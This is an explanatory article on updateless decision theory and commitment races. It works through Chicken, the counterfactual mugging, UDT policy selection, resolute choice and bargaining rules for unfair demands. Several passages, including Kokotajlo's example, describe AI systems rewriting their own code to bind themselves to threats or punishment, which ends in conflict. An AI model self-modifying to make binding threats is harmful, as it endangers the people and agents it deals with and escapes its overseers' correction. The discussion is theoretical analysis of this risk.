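# Updateless Policy Selection and Commitment Races

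## Policies, priors and the race to commit first

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories about how an agent should choose when its observations could have been different. An agent that follows UDT picks a whole plan at the start, using the probabilities it holds then, and keeps to that plan whatever it later sees. Wei Dai proposed the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this literature has appeared.

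In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Updateless policy selection is relevant because an updateless agent acts as if it had promised in advance to follow its plan, so one considered choice of plan can replace a string of hasty promises. But two updateless agents may each want to choose a plan before learning about the other, which creates another commitment race.

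Much of the interest in updatelessness comes from the trouble that standard decision theories have with prediction. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe two identical, deterministic programs playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Causal decision theory, the standard account among academics, ranks actions by the effects they cause. A program that follows it reasons that it cannot affect its copy and that defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2. Much the same problem arises with imperfect prediction, as when a programmer can guess an AI system's choice nine times out of ten. Soares and Fallenstein name choosing whole policies instead of single actions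 as one of two recent ideas that might help.

### Chicken

The game of Chicken is the simplest illustration of why an agent might want to bind itself. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight at each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive on). The payoffs below follow *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), with Alice's payoff first in each cell. Here ε is a number between 0 and 1, so each driver's payoff when both swerve is between the payoffs for winning and backing down.

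| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| **Alice dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best response is the action that is best for it when the other agents' behaviour is taken as fixed. Here the best response to a swerver is to dare, and the best response to a darer is to swerve. There are therefore two stable outcomes, and the drivers prefer different ones. A driver who has to guess should be cautious, because a crash is much worse than any other outcome in the table. With ε at one half, daring is the better choice only for a driver who is at least 95% sure that the other will swerve.

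Now suppose Alice pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Bob is watching. Bob now gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves, and Alice gets 0. She wins by removing her own option to swerve. This works only if Bob sees it while he can still steer and cares only about what happens from then on. It fails if Bob would rather crash than reward such behaviour.

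It also requires Bob to have kept his own wheel. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either has seen the other do it, they crash and lose 10 each. This can happen even if both drivers are sensible. Suppose Alice expects to back down and lose 1 unless she commits. If she commits, she loses 10 if Bob has already committed and nothing otherwise, so committing looks better to her whenever she thinks the chance that he has is below 10%. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5% will both commit, expecting to lose half a point on average, and will lose 10 each.

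### The commitment race

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) stated this pattern in general form in *The Commitment Races problem*. Consequentialists can get caught in races to commit as soon as possible, and commitments made too soon can be disastrous. Kokotajlo did not present the idea as new. The original text dated the discussion back to at least 2016, and a later edit changed the date to 2009.

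Here, a "consequentialist" is an agent that chooses actions entirely by their expected consequences. It therefore gives no weight to history, including whether someone's past malice created its current options. Such an agent will threaten a victim whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, since by the time it hears of the threat, giving in has better consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. In everyday life, reputation restrains them because their actions affect later encounters. A child who hands over lunch money today, for example, can expect to lose it again tomorrow. The restraint weakens as the stakes of a single encounter rise or later encounters become less likely.

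Much of the argument depends on that definition. Someone who refuses extortion on principle is not a consequentialist in this sense, and a threat against such a person may fail. But committing early to resist bullies can also end in disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain they could have hoped for. The two rules can produce different divisions, so when the systems meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying and neither can back down.

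In this account, "first" and "later" refer to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. An agent's place in the race depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. If Alice makes a vow on Monday, and Bob makes one on Tuesday without having heard of hers, Alice gains no advantage from being a day early, and the two count as having committed simultaneously.

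Kokotajlo argues that clever agents may fail to avoid the crash even if they see it coming, because finding a better commitment takes time, and an agent that spends the time may learn of a rival's commitment before making its own. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which a pot of money grows for as long as two players keep passing it back and forth, yet each does best by grabbing it just before the other does. Each agent likewise gains by committing sooner, even though the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first. This gives them a reason to hurry, but Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how strong it is compared with the ordinary reasons for thinking before doing something irreversible. He described his claims as weakly held and said he was unsure whether the problem is a big one.

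People rarely end up in races this stark, perhaps because they are bad at making binding commitments. Kokotajlo describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she could not have carried it out. Software that can alter its own code may be able to bind itself to carrying out its threats.

### Priors and policies

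To say what an updateless agent does differently, one needs a few terms from probability theory. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes in the observations at issue. The usual way to take in an observation $o$ is conditioning, which replaces the prior probability of each hypothesis $H$ with

$$P(H \mid o) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } o)}{P(o)}.$$

In effect, the agent discards every possibility the observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. An updateful agent chooses each action using probabilities updated on everything it has observed so far.

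A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. If Alice can see what Bob does before she acts, she has two possible observations and two actions, so she has four policies. One is to always dare, and another is to do the opposite of what Bob does. With $k$ actions and $n$ possible observations, there are $k^n$ policies, so two actions and twenty observations give more than a million.

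An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior, and follows it even when later observations would favour another action. Despite the name, the agent does not ignore what it observes. Dai illustrated this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A policy here is a table that lists a forecast for every possible sequence of draws. The best table, judged before the first draw, always gives the share of red among the remaining balls, so it starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated on each draw would state the same probabilities, but the updateless agent reads them from a table it chose once, at the start.

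The two kinds of agent choose differently when an action taken after one observation affects how well the agent does after a different one. This happens easily when somebody predicts what the agent will do. It cannot happen with the urn, where a forecast after a red ball does not affect the score after a white one.

### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid on heads and, if so, gives you $1,000. (Nesov's version has a $10,000 prize and swaps heads and tails.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

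An updateful agent conditions on heads. Tails now has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100, refusing is worth $0, and the agent refuses. The prior gives each side of the coin one half, and from there the policies look quite different:

$$\text{pay on heads: } \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1000) = 450, \qquad \text{refuse on heads: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.$$

The paying policy has an expected value of $450 in advance, so the updateless agent pays. Omega does not have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability $r$, whether or not the agent is disposed to pay, then paying is the better policy as long as $r$ is above 55%.

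The updateful agent would have wanted to commit to paying if offered the chance before the toss. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given an early opportunity to commit strictly prefers a choice other than the one it will make in the moment. When the agent stops being willing to commit depends on its decision theory. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning the agent before the toss. An agent that follows causal decision theory will agree to pay if asked before the scan, because its promise can still affect what Omega finds. If asked after the scan, while the coin is still in the air, it will refuse. An agent that follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would be evidence for, still agrees at that point and refuses only once it has seen the coin.

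Nesov set up the problem to rule out the easy arguments for paying. You did not know about the game until the coin had landed, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand. The deal will never be repeated, and there is no parallel world worth counting in which the coin fell the other way. Those who would pay argue that if you want to be the kind of person who pays in this situation, you had better pay when it arises. Others would refuse because the coin has landed and the $1,000 belongs to a world that does not exist. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether to judge a choice from before or after the observation. The expected gain of $450 is a reason to pay only if you already judge the choice from before.

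Even from there, the answer depends on what else is in the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a being that rewards exactly the people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability $p$ and otherwise face Omega's coin toss, and that No-mega also pays $1,000. Then a disposition to pay Omega is worth $450(1-p)$ in expectation and a disposition to refuse is worth $1000p$, so paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below 9/29, or about 31%.

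Puzzles of this sort usually exclude such beings by assumption. As Abram Demski (2024) points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, people who apply UDT to a puzzle generally use the probabilities in its description as the agent's prior. The counterfactual mugging begins with the coin already on heads, so they also have to construct an earlier prior in which heads and tails are equally likely. Demski considers this step far from trivial, since a real agent has to get its prior from somewhere.

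### From the best action to the best policy

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, did not choose a policy at all. It chose a single action, but evaluated that action by the prior. Tyrrell McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it out in full. Let $E$ range over the complete histories that the world might have, let $U(E)$ be the utility of a history, and let $M(o, a, E)$ be the probability that history $E$ comes about if the agent's algorithm returns action $a$ on observation $o$. UDT 1.0 then picks

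$$a^*(o) = \arg\max_a \sum_E M(o, a, E)\, U(E).$$

The formula uses the observation $o$ only to specify which of the algorithm's outputs is being considered. It does not exclude histories in which the agent never observes $o$. In the counterfactual mugging, the sum still includes the tails histories, where Omega's prediction depends on what the algorithm returns for heads, so UDT 1.0 pays.

Dai found a fault in UDT 1.0 in 2010. Suppose Omega copies you, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each copy gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. To find the best output on the observation "1", copy 1 needs to assign probabilities to copy 2's choices. If it thinks copy 2 is equally likely to choose A or B, its own two options have the same expected value, and it has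 to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 runs the same algorithm, reaches the same tie and breaks it the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

The repair, UDT 1.1, moves the maximisation from actions to policies. Write $\pi$ for a policy and $M(\pi, E)$ for the probability of history $E$ if the algorithm implements $\pi$. The agent finds

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_E M(\pi, E)\, U(E)$$

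and then, on observing $o$, does $\pi^*(o)$. In the copying problem there are four policies. Two of them give both copies the same option and earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 for each copy. There is still a tie, but now it is a tie between complete plans. Each copy goes down the same list, stops at the same plan (say, "1 takes A, 2 takes B") and looks up its own number.

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 would correctly choose A if the function $M$ already contained the information that copy 2 would choose B. But UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee such helpful expectations, and unhelpful ones can be self-fulfilling. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a version in which the agent sees how a coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets nothing if it would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that gives more than a two-thirds chance to its counterpart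 asking for $10 expects to do better by also asking for $10. The counterpart reasons the same way, so the expectation proves correct and both get $10 instead of $20. UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and chooses "always ask for $20".

Below, "updateless" means choosing a policy as UDT 1.1 does. Dai later sketched UDT 2, which concerns how long an agent should compute before choosing.

### Logical uncertainty and logical time

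Both formulas depend heavily on $M$. To fill it in for the counterfactual mugging, the agent has to estimate what Omega's prediction procedure would return if the agent's own algorithm returned "pay". An agent with unlimited computing power could work out what these programs output, but real agents are left with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives every mathematical truth probability 1. Dai assigned the task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. The agent's own behaviour adds to the difficulty. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every action the agent will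 not take, and conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined. An agent that knew itself this well could therefore not use conditioning to compare its options.

In logical time, one decision comes before another if the second takes account of the first. This order can be the reverse of the order by the clock. In the version of Chicken that Macé and colleagues study, Alice's opponent moves before she does, but only after he has perfectly predicted her whole policy and worked out his best response. Her policy therefore comes first in logical time, even though he moves first by the clock. This is close to what Kokotajlo meant in saying that "first" is about learning, except that here an agent may learn just by thinking. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo explains that he had this kind of race in mind in the 2019 post. An agent might refuse to update on any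 evidence from its senses and still have to learn about the other players gradually by reasoning, because it is not logically omniscient. If it deduces that an opponent has made a commitment, it has learned of that commitment just as surely as if it had seen the commitment being made.

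## How an updateless policy does the work of commitments

An agent that wants to bind its future self usually needs outside help. In Homer, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to resist when he struggles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) also retells a case from Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man thinks the robber will probably kill them all anyway to eliminate witnesses, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive.

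Commitment devices like these have to be in place before the agent chooses, and each covers only one kind of situation, so an agent that relies on them has a reason to set them up early.

An updateless agent can do without commitments. If it would have wanted to commit in advance to refusing a threat, it refuses when the threat arrives, even though it never made that commitment. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* compares going updateless to making many commitments at once.

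A commenter on Kokotajlo's post explained why an updateless policy might also remove the hurry to commit. Ideally, the agent would work out in advance the best commitment for every branch its life could take, depending on what it observes and decides. That is far too much work, but the agent can instead wait to see which branch it is on, and only then calculate what the full analysis would have prescribed there. It gets the benefit of an early commitment and does the thinking later, when it may be cleverer. The policy can also be flexible. An updateless agent will adopt "find out more about the other driver first, then choose in the following way" if its prior favours that policy.

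### Chicken against a perfect predictor

Macé and colleagues show the advantage in their version of Chicken, where the opponent moves first but already knows how Alice would reply to either move. With the payoffs given earlier, Alice's four policies lead to these outcomes.

| Alice's policy | His payoff if he swerves | His payoff if he dares | His move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −ε | 0 | Dares | −1 |
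| Do the opposite of his move | −1 | 0 | Dares | −1 |
| Copy his move | −ε | −10 | Swerves | −ε |
| Always dare | −1 | −10 | Swerves | 0 |

An updateless Alice compares the entries in the last column and chooses "always dare". An updateful Alice waits for the predictor's move and then makes her best response, which is to do the opposite of whatever he does. If he dares, she swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Her reasoning is correct at that point, but the predictor dares only because he knows she will reason that way. The two policies differ only in how Alice would reply to a dare, and if she would dare back, he never dares.

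The predictor gives way because he is updateful. He treats Alice's policy as a fact about the world and chooses his best response to it. If her policy is "always dare", he loses 1 by giving way and 10 by daring, since daring would cause a crash. He might wish he were the sort of driver who dares regardless, but he still gives way once he has read her policy. In Kokotajlo's terms, he is a coward. Macé and colleagues conclude that agents who are *known* to be updateless have a strategic advantage over updateful ones in a commitment race. Alice's policy would not help her if the predictor could not read it.

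### Whether information can do harm

In this game an updateful agent may prefer not to know something. Suppose Alice is updateful and follows evidential decision theory. If she wears a blindfold, daring is evidence that the predictor foresaw it and swerved, so she dares and gets 0. With her eyes open she gets −1. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as one point for a blindfold, although it only hides a true fact from her. An updateless Alice doesn't need a blindfold because she can watch the predictor and dare anyway.

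Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and invented timeless decision theory (a forerunner of UDT), made the general version of this argument in a reply to Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness. Soto had argued that updateless agents can end up in commitment races, and had described such an agent as scared to learn anything beyond its prior. Yudkowsky did not recognise updatelessness in that description. He wrote that for an updateless agent, learning is just reacting to new information the way its past self would want it to in that branch of possibility, so it should never need to stay ignorant of anything. The one exception he allowed was if some perverse agent punished it specifically for having learned something, and he thought the punishing agent would have to lose by doing so.

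Soto agreed with this definition and said that the frightened agent was a simplification for lay readers. He thinks there is still a difficulty, but that it lies instead in deciding from the prior whether later actions will depend on what the agent learns. The agent remains free to learn whatever it likes. If Alice lets her action depend on the other driver's move, she can avoid a crash with someone who was never going to swerve, but she also lets a predictor exploit her. Soto holds that no rule settles this trade-off for every prior, so agents with different priors will settle it differently.

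Yudkowsky's argument establishes that information cannot hurt an updateless agent *as judged by its own prior*, which is a real advantage over the Alice who would pay for a blindfold. But it doesn't establish that the prior is good. An agent with a bad prior may learn exactly what is about to go wrong and still follow its policy.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands

Yudkowsky also thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to apparent commitments. His example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the second player announces in advance that they will refuse any share below $6. An updateful proposer offers $6, because keeping $4 is better than getting nothing. Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 each is fair, would instead offer $6 with a probability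 slightly below 5/6.

If Yudkowsky's agent agrees to a $6 demand with probability 5/6, the demander expects $5, the same as from asking for a fair share. At any lower probability, asking for a fair share earns the demander more. At 0.8, for example, the demander expects $4.80 and the agent expects $3.20. The other $2 is lost on average, because one time in five there is no deal. The agent expects $0.80 less than the $4 it would get by always giving in, but nobody who can predict its behaviour has a reason to ask for more than $5.

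The same idea covers larger demands. The agent accepts a demand for *d* dollars, where *d* is above 5, with a probability just under 5/*d*. The table gives the figures for a probability of exactly 5/*d*.

| Demand | Chance of agreement | Demander expects | Agent expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
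| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The agent's answer depends on the size of the demand, not on who committed first, so the demander gains nothing from this agent by committing early. The penalty also grows with the demand. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems with slightly different ideas of fairness end up locked in war. Under Yudkowsky's rule, meeting someone who sincerely believes that $6 is a fair share costs the pair $1.67 on average. Yudkowsky also says he has no interest in looking for what the demander hates most and threatening it in return.

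Policy selection alone does not produce this rule. If the demander is certain to predict the agent's policy and make the best response to it, the UDT 1.1 formula favours a much greedier policy, such as refusing every demand above $1. The demander would then settle for $1 and leave the agent $9. The figure of $5 has to come from a view about fairness that the agent already holds. Soto similarly said that Yudkowsky's wish for a policy that never rewards opponents for being more sophisticated is itself a notion of fairness, and he saw no reason to expect most superintelligent agents to share it.

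Soto also argued that a demander could use the rule in reverse, checking what its counterpart regards as fair and punishing it in proportion to how far that is from the demander's own figure. A counterpart that makes best responses would then change its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents will not compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. If he met an opponent who did, he would refuse any offer below $9, and no extra sophistication would get that opponent a better deal. Soto answered that both would then do badly, since Yudkowsky would go without the money he refused.

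Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on bargaining between AI systems, thinks Yudkowsky's answer is inadequate for a related reason. The rule deters a demander who looks at the agent's policy and adjusts to it. But the demander may have committed before looking, for the same reason as the agent, which is that those who compromise to avoid conflict lose bargaining power. This commitment can be reasonable. Suppose a fraction *g* of the people a demander will meet give in to a demand for $6, and the rest agree with probability 0.8. Always demanding $6 then brings in 4.80 + 1.20*g* dollars on average, while always demanding $5 brings in $5, because everyone agrees to it. Demanding $6 is better if *g* is above one in six. A demander who expects to meet enough people who give in can therefore commit to demanding $6, knowing that it will do worse against agents like Yudkowsky's.

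In his reply, Kokotajlo distinguishes being exploited from being harmed. Exploitation has to benefit the exploiter, so nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, just as nobody can exploit a rock. But such an agent may still suffer badly if someone carries out a threat anyway. DiGiovanni accepts the distinction and adds that an agent might carry out an unprofitable threat because it committed to doing so when the commitment looked profitable. He expects such commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably want to take the risk only if it had extreme values and little to lose. Kokotajlo also suspects that various forces favour fair and cooperative agents, but he is far from confident that they are strong enough to eliminate the problem.

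Wei Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He said he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, and Dai did not know how to turn that into a decision theory, even one as informal as his first descriptions of UDT. He thought it just as plausible that agents would try to win the races by being as clever as they could, or would do some messy mixture of racing and trading.

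Yudkowsky's rule also works unusually well in the Ultimatum game. With $10 to divide, most people's idea of a fair split is close to the middle, so two agents who both follow the rule will usually lose little or nothing. In a negotiation over territory or computing power, it may be much less clear what an equal share would be, and the further apart two agents' ideas of fairness are, the more deals they lose under the rule. The rule is useful because it makes early commitment pointless against one kind of agent in a game where fairness is easy to define, but it doesn't solve the general problem of commitment races.

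### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Long before UDT existed, philosophers were debating plans that become unattractive by the time you have to carry them out. One of their favourite cases is Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. You will get the money in the morning and may keep it whether or not you drink. Kavka rules out side bets and hypnotists. Most people would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you have nothing left to gain by drinking, and if you know at midnight that you won't drink, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

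A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and abandons it when something else looks better. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and considers only plans it will carry out. In Kavka's case, it foresees that it will not drink, so it never forms the intention or gets the money. A resolute chooser decides to drink, gets the money and then drinks. In the perfect-predictor game, sophisticated choice likewise gives Alice −1, because she knows she would swerve after a dare, while resolute choice gives her 0.

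David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. On their view, being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves your concerns, even when it tells you to take an action that doesn't. People who always choose the best action at the time do worse in cases like Kavka's toxin puzzle. Michael Bratman defended a milder view, on which a plan creates some rational pressure to stick to it and planners should avoid changes they will later regret. This explains why someone saving for retirement should not keep making exceptions. Drinking the toxin is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no widespread agreement that it is rational, and people who find it absurd count it against Gauthier and McClennen.

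Updatelessness resembles resolute choice but does not need an earlier plan. An updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging even though it never resolved to. Resolute choice can be extended to this case if the agent is bound by what it *would* have resolved had it considered the matter. Sylvester Kollin, who co-wrote *Open-minded updatelessness*, finds McClennen's own account unclear, because resoluteness sometimes seems to be an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to how the present choice came about.

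Parfit had a different objection. He agreed that it can be rational to make yourself into someone who ignores threats, but denied that it is therefore rational to ignore them. He imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and has used them to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. One day the bomber momentarily forgets this and demands a coconut under threat. The other man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was irrational to refuse, even though it had been rational to adopt the disposition that led to the refusal.

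An updateless agent would also have refused, provided its prior made such a lapse unlikely enough. Parfit might even have advised someone to become an updateless agent. But he would have called the final refusal a mistake that it was rational to risk, whereas for an updateless agent it is the correct choice.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to a version of resolute choice that lets options the agent has already passed up affect a later choice. John Broome's example of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, illustrates the issue. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Assume that obeying is neither better nor worse than saving Isaac, nor equally good. Abraham sets out to obey but turns back at the foot of the mountain. Isaac is alive but no longer trusts his father, so Abraham would have done better to stay at home. A resolute chooser might refuse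 to turn back for that reason. Applied here, Gustafsson's objection is that Abraham can no longer stay at home, so that option should not affect his choice now. None of his remaining options is better than turning back.

Gustafsson defends a general principle behind this, which he calls decision-tree separability: the rational choice at any point depends only on what lies ahead. If the principle is right, updatelessness is wrong, because an updateless agent gives weight to possibilities it can no longer reach. But a defender of updatelessness will conclude instead that the principle is wrong, so appealing to it is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

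Kollin made a similar complaint about an argument on the other side. Soto had called causal and evidential decision theory dynamically unstable because their followers need a commitment in order to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Kollin pointed out that a sophisticated chooser who refuses to pay is consistent, since it never planned to pay. Soto explained that he called a theory stable if it always acts the same as its own resolute version, and so never needs commitments. Kollin replied that this sounded a bit question-begging. The definition counts any departure from resolute choice as instability, and someone who sees nothing good in resolute choice has no reason to consider such a departure a defect.

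In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers the more neutral-sounding principle that any plan it is rational to choose should also be rational to carry out. Some forms of causal decision theory violate it. But sophisticated choosers can satisfy it by avoiding plans they would later abandon, and resolute choosers can satisfy it by sticking to the plans they choose, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one kind of chooser to the other.

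Dai suggested asking whether an agent that could rewrite itself to follow any decision theory would keep the one it has. Philosophers have a similar test, and call a decision theory self-recommending if, by its own standards, it is among the permissible theories to use. Sophisticated choice seems to fail, because before the coin lands in the counterfactual mugging, a sophisticated chooser would rather turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin agreed that sophisticated choice might be self-undermining, but thought this could depend on how one interprets the theory.

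This is better evidence for updatelessness than the charge of instability, because it judges sophisticated choice by that theory's own standard. Parfit would still not have accepted it as a refutation. He argued that a theory of rationality may require you to acquire beliefs that contradict it, because having them leads to better consequences, and that this would not make the beliefs true. And even if an agent that follows sophisticated choice would replace that theory, it doesn't follow that an updateless agent would keep its own design.

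Distinguishing the best action from the best policy does not much help an agent that has to act. If Alice sees the predictor dare, she still has to choose between swerving and daring, even if she is told that swerving is the best action and daring belongs to the best policy. Some people think this distinction reconciles the two camps, since updateful theories say which action is best and updateless theories say which policy is best, so they could both be right. Demski argues against this reconciliation in *coherent care*.

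### What the cure requires

The case for updatelessness is only as good as the prior. Macé and colleagues illustrate this by adding a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. Let $p$ be the prior probability that she is facing him and not the normal predictor. If her policy is "always dare", she gets 0 against the normal predictor and −10 against the crazy one. If she does the opposite of her opponent's move, both of them dare and she gets −1 either way. So

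$$U(\text{always dare}) = -10p, \qquad U(\text{do the opposite}) = -1,$$

and always daring is the better policy only if $p$ is below 1/10.

Suppose Alice puts $p$ at 5%. Always daring has an expected value of −0.5, so she adopts it, and then she sees her opponent dare. The normal predictor would have swerved, so she is now certain she faces the crazy one. She can lose 1 by swerving or 10 by driving on, and an updateless Alice drives on. If 5% was a sound estimate, this is the bad luck she accepted when she chose the policy. If the true figure is 30%, her policy loses 3 points on average, whereas doing the opposite of her opponent's move would lose 1.

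Will MacAskill built a more extreme case against functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. In one retelling, you must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning. A predictor put a live bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left the left-hand box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. You look into the left-hand box and see the bomb. A policy of taking that box even when you see a bomb is almost certain to save you the cleaning, so an agent that thinks this is worth the tiny risk takes the box and burns to death. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection. Defenders reply that in nearly every case a person with this policy finds the box empty. The defenders have the better argument if the error rate really is that low, but anyone who saw the bomb would have good reason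 to wonder whether they had been right about the predictor.

Kokotajlo has come to distrust even commitments that look good. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later wrote that he was glad he couldn't commit to anything. He also saw a difficulty in the suggestion that an updateless agent can do its thinking later, by asking what it would have committed to beforehand with its present intelligence. The agent has to decide how much of its present knowledge to imagine having had. If it includes the knowledge that people are likely to threaten it, the answer may be to give in, and then bullies will take advantage of it. If it leaves out too much, it will make commitments that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo recalled hearing of several ways to decide what to include, none of which solved the problem.

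The other requirement is an opponent who responds to the agent's policy. The crazy predictor doesn't respond at all, but an opponent who responds and sometimes misreads the policy can also remove the advantage. Suppose Alice is choosing between "always dare" and "do the opposite", and her opponent identifies her policy correctly with probability $r$ and otherwise mistakes it for the other one. If she always dares, she crashes whenever he is wrong, for an expected value of $-10(1-r)$. If she does the opposite, she loses 1 whenever he is right and nothing when he is wrong, for an expected value of $-r$. Always daring is better only if $r$ is above 10/11, or about 91%.

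An opponent may also refuse to look. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post observed that a driver can defeat the trick with the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that the blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, since a driver who wears one has decided to act on prior beliefs and hopes that the other driver will notice and adjust. Similarly, an agent that puts off its calculations until it needs them may be harder to predict than one with a simple vow. The commenter who recommended waiting conceded that this could be very harmful to the agent in some situations. An agent gets the benefit of a policy only if its opponents learn enough about the policy in time to adjust, and are willing to do so.

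## Why two updateless agents can race each other

Always daring worked for Alice because the predictor read her policy and gave way. If Bob is updateless too, he has the same reason as Alice to dare regardless of the other driver's policy, and if both do so, neither gives way.

Two agents can race to become updateless long before they meet. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that consequentialist agents have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible, because doing so is like making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless on Tuesday uses its Tuesday beliefs as its prior, and these already reflect anything it heard on Monday. Nothing it hears on Wednesday can weaken its bargaining position. If Alice heard on Monday that Bob had committed to daring, the best policy by her Tuesday prior is to swerve. On Sunday, when she still thought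 this commitment unlikely, her best policy was to dare. Judging by her Sunday beliefs, she should therefore fix her prior before any news of Bob can reach her. Bob can reason in the same way about her.

Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is strongest in acausal bargaining, where agents influence each other through prediction without ever communicating. If many others are following an agent's thoughts and basing their decisions on them, the agent cannot bluff and always has an incentive to commit before thinking further.

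### The "most meta" competition

Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, traces the race to the aim of UDT. An agent that follows UDT wants to understand how other agents' policies depend on its own and choose the policy that shapes them most to its advantage, rather than take their policies as given and react to them. Demski describes this as always trying to win a "most meta" competition. The agent wants the option of moving first, but this doesn't commit it to deciding early, since it can use an early move to postpone its decision.

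A UDT agent gets this option against an updateful opponent. Against another UDT agent, learning about the opponent conflicts with moving first. To find out how Bob's policy depends on hers, Alice has to examine Bob. But if what she finds changes her policy, she is reacting to him, and he has moved first in logical time. She therefore has to decide how she will use her findings before she has any. Bob is trying to do the same, and Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

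The decision also gets harder as the time for it gets shorter. In Chicken, Alice has four policies for replying to Bob's action. If she wants a rule that picks one of them for each of Bob's four policies, she has 4⁴ = 256 rules to compare. Yet to influence Bob, she has to choose early, and her choice has to be simple enough for him to predict. Demski concludes that two people choosing policies early are in the same position as two people choosing actions late, except that they have more options and less time to think. In effect, each has to decide without seeing the other's decision, which is a poor way to coordinate.

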